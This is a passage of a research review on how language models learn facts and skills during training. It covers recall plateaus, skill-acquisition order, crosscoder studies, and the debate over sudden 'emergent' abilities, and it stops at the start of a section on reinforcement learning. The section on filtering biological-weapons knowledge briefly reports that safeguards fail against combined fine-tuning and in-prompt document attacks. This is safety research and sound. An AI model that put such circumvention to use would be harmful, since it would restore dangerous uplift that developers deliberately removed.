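During the plateau, the network was learning how to recall facts. To predict a birthplace, it has to carry information from the person's name to the position just before the birthplace. Until its attention heads do this, errors in the prediction mostly change the wrong parts of the network. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network but made it use the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

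The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The network could develop its recall mechanism on the common people and then use it for the rare ones. But an uneven mixture slows the next phase, because the rarest people appear less often. Changing the mixture during training gave the best results.

A large language model has presumably developed mechanisms like these from common facts long before it encounters most rare ones. It may then need fewer exposures to a new rare fact than a small network trained from scratch, as long as the fact fits a pattern of recall the model already has. The experiments don't show how many fewer. They also use the same kind of invented biographies as the storage and mixing experiments, so much of the most precise evidence on rare facts comes from a single artificial task.

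### Taking a subject out

If models need enough exposure to a subject to learn it, developers can prevent them from learning it by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. The stricter filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage.

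The researchers used questions on related but harmless biology to avoid testing for dangerous information directly. The filtered models did poorly on these questions, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

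These questions measure book knowledge, which is only part of what tests of biological uplift examine. The same filter might also work less well on much larger models. If Gu and colleagues' threshold applies, a model with a hundred times as many parameters could learn facts about 200 to 370 times rarer, so it might learn enough from the relevant documents that a filter misses. That is a long extrapolation from small networks, but it suggests that filters would need to become more thorough as models grow.

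Filtering also has a more immediate limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A safeguard added after pretraining helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Supplied text also makes up for missing knowledge of harmless subjects. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere.

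## In what order do language models acquire skills, and can the order be predicted?

A model can learn a rare fact if it sees enough mentions of it, but how quickly it learns a composite skill also depends on what it can already do. For example, a model that can't turn "run" into "running" will probably fail to turn it into "RUNNING". If such dependencies determine the order of learning, someone who knew them could predict which skills a half-trained model would learn next.

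### A similar order in different models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this idea with 91 small tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations, for example by translating "hola" into English and spelling the answer backwards. The researchers ran the tasks on open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis.

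The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changing letter case, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation, and finally many harder tasks and chains. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 between Amber, a model trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, which was trained with much more code, so the order doesn't depend entirely on one mixture of text.

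The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers ranked every task a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that failed the same hard tasks would therefore appear to agree, even if they learned the easier ones in different orders.

Agreement also drops when emergence is defined by a relative threshold, where a task emerges once the model reaches some fraction, such as half, of its own best accuracy on that task. The average correlation is then about 0.5, and for one pair of models it is 0.08. The researchers point out that relative thresholds give weak models early emergence dates for tasks they never master. For example, a model whose accuracy peaks at 4% passes the halfway mark at 2%. A fixed threshold is therefore better for judging when a skill becomes usable. But the drop suggests that the models are more similar in which tasks are hard for them than in when they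 start to improve on each task.

### Chains learned before their parts

Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their two components in 54 of 76 comparisons. They came before one component in 19 comparisons and before both in three. In a random order without ties, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times. So learning a composite task does seem to depend on learning its components, but the dependency is far from strict. The 54 probably also include some composite tasks that never emerged and so could not have come before their components. Models usually scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that involved spelling a word backwards.

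All three cases in which a chain came before both components involved finding a first letter. One possible reason is that the simple version of this task used whole sentences, while the chains used single words, which may be easier. Some chains also allow a shortcut. "Hello" and "hola" begin with the same letter, so a model can give the first letter of the Spanish translation without translating. A network may therefore solve a task without using the components from which a person built it.

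This makes strict theories of skill dependency hard to test. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model acquires an advanced skill only after learning all the skill's prerequisites. It also assumes that a model can combine two skills only if the training text connects them through enough different pairs of concepts. The 22 exceptions count against the first assumption, unless the components in those chains were never real prerequisites.

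### Predicting the curve of an untested task

In the study of 91 tasks, the researchers also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop, without testing the model on that task during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before its answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. They then predicted the composite task's learning curve as a weighted average of the other tasks' curves, with each weight based on how similar that task's internal activity was to the composite task's.

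Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² was between about 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a prediction with the right shape can score well even if it is consistently too high. The typical error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. Predicting from the simple tasks alone increased that error by 13.5 points on average, so knowing when a model learned the parts only partly predicted how well it would combine them.

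The method can't yet forecast when a model will acquire a new skill, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, and it predicts accuracy at each checkpoint from accuracy on other tasks at the same checkpoint. It could still save developers from testing a known skill at every checkpoint. The tasks are also very simple, and a stable order among plurals, translations and capital letters is weak evidence that debugging a large program or planning a laboratory experiment will have an equally predictable place in the order.

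### Difficulty divided by demand

In the original quantization model, a skill's place in the learning order depends only on how useful it is across the training text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* adds a second factor, which is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the training examples needs a certain skill. This fraction is the demand for the skill. Each such example moves the weights a distance *s*, on average, in the direction that builds the skill, and the other examples contribute nothing systematic. One training step with step size η therefore makes progress of about η*ps*. If the network has to cover a distance *d* before the skill works reliably, the time it needs is

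time ≈ d/(ηps) = κ/(ηp), where κ = d/s

The conditional difficulty, κ, falls when the network learns something it can reuse. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn from scratch, but a network that can already square numbers only has to square three times.

The staircase lamps show how large this saving might be. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six switches out of 100, so a lamp controlled by six switches is very hard to learn directly. But suppose the network has already learned 500 three-switch lamps, and two of them together use exactly those six switches. It then only has to find the right pair among about 125,000.

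The researchers tested the role of demand on 64 lamps, each controlled by two switches so that all were about equally difficult. Networks generally learned the common lamps sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with other random choices, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency therefore didn't fully determine the order, even among lamps of about equal difficulty.

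Next, they trained networks on pairs of lamps in which the "child" lamp depended on its own switches and its "parent" lamp's state. They varied only how often each lamp appeared in training.

| Frequency of the child relative to its parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When the child came up often enough, the network usually learned it without first learning the parent. The training data can therefore reverse the order in which a network learns a skill and its component, which may explain some of the exceptions in language models. A model might learn that 12 × 12 is 144, because so many texts mention it, long before it can multiply other two-digit numbers.

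In a deeper hierarchy of 60 lamps, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency. After allowing for frequency, each extra level of the hierarchy added about 14% to the learning time, so depth slowed learning only slightly in this experiment.

A further experiment suggests that adding training targets for the intermediate steps can also help teach a composite skill. The researchers trained small language-model-style networks to write numerals in words, using only 300 examples. Accuracy was particularly low on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. Adding the intermediate targets raised accuracy on these numbers from 62% to 89% with the same 300 examples.

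The theory's main weakness is that nobody can yet measure conditional difficulty accurately in advance. If a rare skill arrives before a common one, a defender can always say that the rare skill must have been easier given what the network knew. For the numerals, the researchers estimated difficulty from how widely a skill's updates were spread across the network, which they call a simple proxy. They haven't tested the theory on natural language or large language models.

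### When a rare skill doesn't have to wait long

The formula implies that an equally difficult skill needed a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a much smaller delay when they trained a small network on two parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network started to improve rapidly on it only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect, and also saw it when one task depended on another.

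For two independent tasks, the explanation is the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so rare tasks cause small movements. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the updates so that weights with small slopes can still move a long way. In SignGD, an extreme version of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount and the slope determines only the direction. While the common task still causes large errors, it determines the direction for nearly all the weights. Once the network has learned the common task, the rare task determines the direction instead, and the weights move just as fast as before.

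Liu and colleagues describe this as competition for a shared resource. If u_i is the part of task *i* that the network still has to learn, and p_i is the task's frequency,

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + N₀)

N₀ is the effort lost to noise in training. When N₀ is zero, the rates for all tasks add up to η, so the network's total learning speed stays constant however rare the remaining tasks are. The table shows the equation's predictions for two tasks in this case, counting a task as learned at 99%.

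| How much rarer the second task is | Its progress when the first is learned | Its learning time relative to the first | The same with plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37% | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 4.5% | 1.9 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.5% | 2.0 times | 1,000 times |

But if any effort is wasted, the equation adds a delay of about 4.6N₀/(ηp) to the learning of a task with frequency *p*. The delay is small for common tasks but large for very rare ones, so frequency matters again for the rarest tasks. Liu and colleagues found that smaller batches of examples and larger step sizes increase the waste. In a large language model, where a skill may be needed only once in a million tokens, this delay could easily make up most of the learning time.

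Real training with Adam seems to lie between the extremes. In the experiment with 500 lamps, rarer lamps took longer to solve, but the delay grew more slowly than their rarity. An intermediate rule may also help explain why the quantization model gets the scaling exponents wrong. The pure domino effect makes the exponents for data and parameters equal, which is closer to the refitted Chinchilla values. Liu and colleagues don't claim that it fully describes scaling, and in their lamp experiments the best optimizer settings gave results between the two predictions. The time a model needs to learn a rare skill therefore depends partly on how developers train it, so counting examples in the text isn't enough to predict that time.

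### Narrow skills that need broad training

If learned skills make later ones easier, removing the earlier skills from the training data should make the later ones harder to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an artificial task whose skills depended on one another in a hierarchy. Networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of examples to learn one narrow skill within that range. The broad data greatly sped up learning by serving as a curriculum, in which the network could learn easier skills before the harder one.

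Someone who wanted a model that could only referee football might therefore fail if they trained it only on refereeing decisions, because it might also need ordinary text about players, positions and the order of events. Similarly, a developer who wanted a model with only a dangerous skill might have to build a fairly general model first. Developers of general models may also unintentionally teach them most of the components of that skill. The filtered models in the last section show a version of this, since they could use the biological information they were missing when it appeared in the prompt.

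Cutting a skill out of a finished general model is also difficult, because *On the creation of narrow AI* reports that skills often aren't confined to a particular set of components that someone could keep or delete. It is uncertain how far either result applies to large language models, since real skills may depend on one another less strictly than those in an artificial task.

### Following features through training

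Test scores show when a skill appears, but not what changes inside the model. A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would be hard to interpret, because each would learn its own dictionary and nothing would guarantee that feature 500 meant the same thing in both. A crosscoder solves this by using one dictionary for several checkpoints. It approximates the internal activity at checkpoint *c* as

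activity at c ≈ f₁ × d₁(c) + f₂ × d₂(c) + …, plus a constant

f₁ measures how strongly the input activates feature 1 and is the same for every checkpoint. The direction d₁(c) is the pattern that the feature contributes at checkpoint *c*. If the length of d₁(c) is almost zero early in training and large later on, the feature has emerged in between.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three open models with about a billion parameters each learned to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". In Pythia, accuracy rose from about chance after 128 million tokens of training to more than 90% after 4 billion. To find the features responsible, they used crosscoders with 16,384 features, estimated how much deleting each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared this effect between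 checkpoints.

After 1 billion tokens, the important features included ones for word pieces, such as "-ists", and particular nouns, such as "woman". After 4 billion, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By 286 billion, others responded to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens, so the way a model produces its answers can keep changing while its test score stays flat.

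A similar change took place in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Some of its early features worked in only one language, but more features worked across several languages as training continued. After 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of the most important features for agreement in number. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, possibly because their agreement rules are more complex.

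In these results, the features for single word endings came before the feature for a whole class of nouns. This is consistent with the rule that broad distinctions come first, because the class is broad only in the number of words it covers. In tokenized text, "-ists" is a simple pattern, while "plural noun for people" combines many words that look different. A general concept can therefore be composite and be learned late.

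Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge limits to the evidence. The results depend on which checkpoints they chose, people had to judge what each feature meant, and features from very early checkpoints were especially hard to interpret. They also used an approximation to estimate what deleting a feature would do.

### Knowledge that the output doesn't show yet

Early in training, test answers can also be misleading about when a model acquires a skill. A language model's last step, the readout, turns its internal activity into a score for every possible next token, and training has to adjust the readout's weights too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that at training step 512, a simple probe could tell almost perfectly from the activity of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's choice between "is" and "are"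 was still no better than chance. Probes that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the words alone didn't reveal the answer.

They then trained several very small models that differed in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the model's answers caught up sooner with what a probe could find, although the final losses were almost the same. Two models can therefore seem to acquire a skill at different times when one is only slower to express it.

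This matters most at the very start of training, because Pythia's readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through (roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens). The jump in subject–verb agreement that Bayazit and colleagues studied happened around the same time, so part of it may reflect the changing readout. The dates for the 91 tasks are less likely to be affected, because most of those checkpoints come much later.

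He and colleagues also describe another crosscoder method, from Ge and colleagues' *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*. This method counts a feature as active at a checkpoint only if it contributes enough there, so a feature can appear or fade during training while keeping its place in the dictionary.

### Why features are hard to count

The number of features in a checkpoint's dictionary depends partly on the dictionary's size, so it can't be treated as the number of concepts the model has learned. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues' study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that sparse autoencoders learned features for concepts roughly in order of how often those concepts appeared in the data. Michaud and colleagues cite this result in their own work on sparse autoencoders.

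A small dictionary, for instance, would probably have an entry for the element oxygen but none for hafnium. A larger dictionary might add hafnium, even though the model hadn't changed. The result describes the order in which a growing dictionary finds concepts, which may differ from the order in which the model learned them.

Feature splitting distorts the count in the other direction, since one entry for birds may become separate entries for canaries, robins and finches.

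Concepts that vary continuously, such as the time of year, make this worse. When Michaud and colleagues trained a small autoencoder with 24 entries on points around a circle, each entry covered a short arc, so someone counting features would find 24 concepts instead of one.

Their model also shows how much this can cost the rarer concepts. Suppose that feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where *i* is a feature's place in order of frequency, and that the loss on a continuous concept falls as n^−β when it gets *n* entries. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found by a dictionary with N entries grows only as

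N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In other toy examples, where the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping, so real networks may avoid the problem.

A crosscoder's dictionary is the same size for every checkpoint, so a feature that appears late can't be the result of a larger dictionary. But a crosscoder can still split one concept across many features, and with only 16,384 entries it probably misses most of the rare concepts that a model acquires late in training.

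## Do new abilities arrive suddenly or gradually?

A skill can be present in a model's internal activity before it shows in the model's answers, so whether it seems to arrive suddenly depends partly on what researchers measure. They began to argue about this when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. On sums with three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

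Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. They were claiming both that the change is sharp and that it is unpredictable, and there is much better evidence against the first claim than against the second.

### Scoring a ten-token answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and each token independently has probability *p* of being right. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10.

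| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so a researcher might conclude that it had no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that token errors aren't really independent, but say the approximation still gives curves like the published ones.

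"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When scored by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

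*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets one token wrong, but its answer is too low by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of the metric, but it barely weakens the argument, which is about whether the model changed abruptly. Someone who needs correct sums should still use exact match, and for that person the model does jump from useless to useful.

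Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while accuracy was still near chance. But they thought the metric was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. On a few tasks, such as translating French into English, performance jumped even under metrics that give partial credit.

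### How much of a jump the metric can explain

The same formula gives a rough idea of how sharp a jump the metric alone could produce. If the average loss per token, in nats, is ℓ and the answer has L tokens, the chance of getting the whole answer right is about

e^(−Lℓ)

Suppose ℓ falls as a power law, in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of N. On such a plot, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models, but the steepness depends only on α. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, a rise from 10% to 90% would take about 8,700 times as many parameters, so the improvement would be gradual.

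Some real jumps were much steeper. Berti and colleagues cite results by Ganguli and colleagues in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. To match these results, the formula needs an α of about 0.8 for the first step and about 0.93 for the second. A single smooth curve therefore fits all three points fairly well, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, although three points are easy to fit. But the loss on these sums must have fallen far faster than the average loss on text, so a forecaster who had only the scaling law for average loss would have expected accuracy to improve much more slowly.

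### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem. Suppose a question asks whether miners took a canary or a robin underground. The probabilities below are invented.

| Stage | Probability of "canary" | Probability of "robin" | Canary's share of the two | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 0.2% | 33% | Robin |
| Middle | 10% | 15% | 40% | Robin |
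| Late | 40% | 10% | 80% | Canary |

Between the early and middle stages, the model learns that the sentence needs the name of a small bird. The probability of the right answer rises a hundredfold, but the probability of the wrong answer rises by nearly the same factor, so the score stays at zero. The score changes only when the model learns the subtler distinction between the two birds. People who write tests usually choose plausible wrong options, so multiple-choice tests tend to measure subtle distinctions, which networks often learn late.

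Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much some scoring methods reduce the predictability of a model's performance. For five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they checked how closely a model's score on each question tracked the computing used to train it. On a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with computing above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the right answer's probability relative to the available options only, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

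The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, didn't restore predictability. In the 2023 paper, switching to this score had made the apparent jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappear. A continuous metric can therefore make a curve smoother without making it easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that to forecast a multiple-choice score, researchers also have to predict the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options.

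Continuous metrics do not always remove the jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still saw jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese test when they used the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. The jumps that Gu and colleagues found in models' knowledge of invented biographies also appear in the loss.

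### Induction heads

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, argue that performance curves like these cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They would want evidence that the network's internal organisation had changed. The best-known example of such a change comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how language models learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

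Suppose a story mentions a canary called Pip Marlow, and "Pip" appears again two pages later. A model can predict that "Marlow" comes next even if it has never seen the name in training. It does this with two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Marlow" records that "Pip" came before it. When "Pip" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of the token there, "Marlow".

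Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed within a short period early in training. In that period, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Single-layer models, which can't chain two heads together as induction heads require, showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small attention-only models, but for larger models it is mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

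The improvement is probably so abrupt because an induction head combines two parts, and neither is much use for this purpose without the other. A record of the previous token doesn't help predict "Marlow" until a later head uses it, and that head has nothing to use until the record exists.

### Breakthroughs that the loss curve doesn't show

The bump from induction heads is unusual, because a model's loss curve is smooth for most of training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes in the smooth parts. Splitting the loss by example wasn't enough, because a single token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore also split it by the direction in which the weights moved. For each example and direction, the contribution is roughly

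change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved

with a correction for curvature. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most, and then grouped tokens whose curves along a direction had similar shapes.

Their first test used a small network that added three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits, but at most about half the tokens in any group came from sums that involved carrying a 1. When they split the loss by direction, that share rose to 97% in the best group. More than a third of the groups also showed a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while the ordinary loss curves showed none there.

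They then trained a 40-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In some directions, the loss on one group fell while the loss on a similar group rose.

However, the breakthroughs appear in the part of the loss attributed to one direction, and the full loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth. The model's predictions for those tokens may therefore have improved gradually, even if one contributing change was sudden. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of compute, so nobody knows whether the same breakthroughs occur in large models.

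### Features that form during a plateau

Conversely, a network can make gradual progress internally while it seems to be learning nothing. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and finding a path through a network of points. As they increased the computing used for training, the loss on six of the tasks improved slowly or not at all, then dropped steeply. A harsh metric can't explain the drop, because they were measuring the loss itself.

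The researchers then used probes to look for the intermediate results that the standard algorithms would calculate, such as the carry when adding two numbers. Models still on the plateau already contained information about carries for the first few digits, well beyond what a probe could read from the same network with random weights. Naidu and colleagues call intermediate results learned during the plateau "quiet features".

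A network can learn a useful feature without becoming more accurate. In binary addition, for example, each digit of the answer depends on the two digits above it and the carry, and changing any one of these three flips the answer digit. A network that has worked out only two of them therefore still does no better than chance.

To check whether the features mattered, Naidu and colleagues removed them from networks that could do the tasks. Removing the carry feature raised the loss on 16-digit binary addition from almost zero to about 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the information about the next input digit had no effect on performance on 16-digit sums, but made performance on 32-digit sums much worse.

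This shows that a working network uses some of these features, but it is weaker evidence that the skill grows out of their early versions. Many of the quiet features became harder to read again after the loss dropped, possibly because the networks had switched to another way of representing the same information. The features also formed in a looser order than the algorithms suggest, since some that depend on each other seemed to form at the same time.

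*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same point, and treats this as evidence of a real reorganisation. The agreement would be more convincing if the measures were independent. Learning to spell whole words, for instance, would presumably change both a model's word length and its vocabulary.

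### How gradual progress becomes a sudden result

Besides missing parts, competition between answers can make steady progress look sudden. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and usually the token with the highest score wins. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the right one's lead over the wrong one grows steadily from −4 to 4. The probability of the right token is

1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

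| Lead of the right token | Its probability | Top choice |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | Wrong |
| −2 | 12% | Wrong |
| 0 | 50% | Tied |
| 2 | 88% | Right |
| 4 | 98% | Right |

The lead grows by the same amount each time, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve and the top choice flips all at once. The same thing can happen when a network has two methods for a task, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer and a rule that it is slowly learning. The rule doesn't change the top choice until it outweighs the shortcut.

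Learning itself can also speed up, as it does in the two-layer networks that Saxe and colleagues studied. A harsh metric can exaggerate this acceleration, and the test score alone won't show how much of the apparent speedup is real.

Performance can even get worse for a while during training. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on some combinations of size, colour and shape and tested it on others. Accuracy on the new combinations could rise, fall and rise again, as their analysis of a two-layer network had predicted. Someone who tested a checkpoint from the dip might wrongly conclude that the model was losing the ability to combine concepts.

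### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most scaling curves have one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train several times. But the outcome of training depends partly on the random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that some jumps appear because runs of the same size tend either to succeed or fail, with few results in between.

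Researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on tasks such as counting, then tested them on inputs longer than those used in training. Near the size where the ability appeared, the results formed two clusters. As the networks got bigger, the proportion of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose smoothly, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

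Training only one model of each size can hide a steady increase in the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, in which every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump could come after any of the first four sizes. About 41% of the time, at least one model would succeed while a larger one failed, which would also hide the steady increase.

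Such jumps are more than noise. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the two clusters remain when Zhao and colleagues use a continuous measure of loss. The clusters also appear suddenly, at a model size well below the one where most runs succeed. But the size at which a particular series of models seems to gain the ability is partly random.

The evidence for large language models is less direct. For MMLU, the researchers took models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last attention layer and output layer, and trained them further with 80 different seeds. The results again formed two clusters, but resetting part of a trained model may not produce the same variation as training from scratch. A developer with only one very large model can't check whether repeated training runs would form two clusters.

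Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But these models differed in design and training text as well as size. If each model family had a jump at a different size, the average over thousands of models would still be smooth, so the result is weak evidence about what happens within one family.

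### Predicting an ability before it appears

A score that stays flat as models grow is poor evidence that larger models can't gain the ability. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design. A smaller PaLM, trained with about an eighth as much computing, had still failed.

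Measuring very low success rates can give more warning. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right will produce a correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. Sampling thousands of answers can detect this rate and show whether it is rising from model to model. This works if the metric is only hiding progress, but it won't help if the model is still assembling the parts of a composite skill and its answers are no better than guesses.

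In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) give small models extra training on the task itself. This makes the ability appear in smaller models, and with more examples it appears in still smaller ones. They fit a curve to this shift and use it to estimate when a model without the extra training would acquire the ability. In some cases, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have it. That margin is useful but smaller than the eightfold gap in PaLM's case. The method also needs good training examples, which may be hard to get for tacit laboratory skills.

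Pretraining loss may also help predict when an ability will appear. Du and colleagues found that on some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models of different sizes stayed near chance until their loss fell below roughly the same threshold. Once researchers know the threshold, they can use a scaling law to estimate how large a training run is needed to reach it. But if all the models they have tested have losses above the threshold, the results give little indication of where it lies. The threshold can also depend on the training text. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same loss after a change in training data but very different abilities.

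In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed earlier results and found that task scores closely fit a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores jumped, got worse, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. Averages over many tasks are more predictable, as Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 when they combined dozens of benchmarks, but forecasters can't use an average to predict when a model will acquire one particular skill.

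## Does reinforcement learning change which fine skills are learned?

In pretraining, when a model learns a skill depends largely on how often that skill helps it predict text. Reinforcement learning weakens this link because developers choose the tasks the model practises. A skill that would help with one token in a million on the web can come up in every practice problem. Forecasters therefore need to know what developers have chosen to train, as well as how rare each skill is in text.

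### Choosing what to practise

The most common form of RL for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running tests on the model's code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

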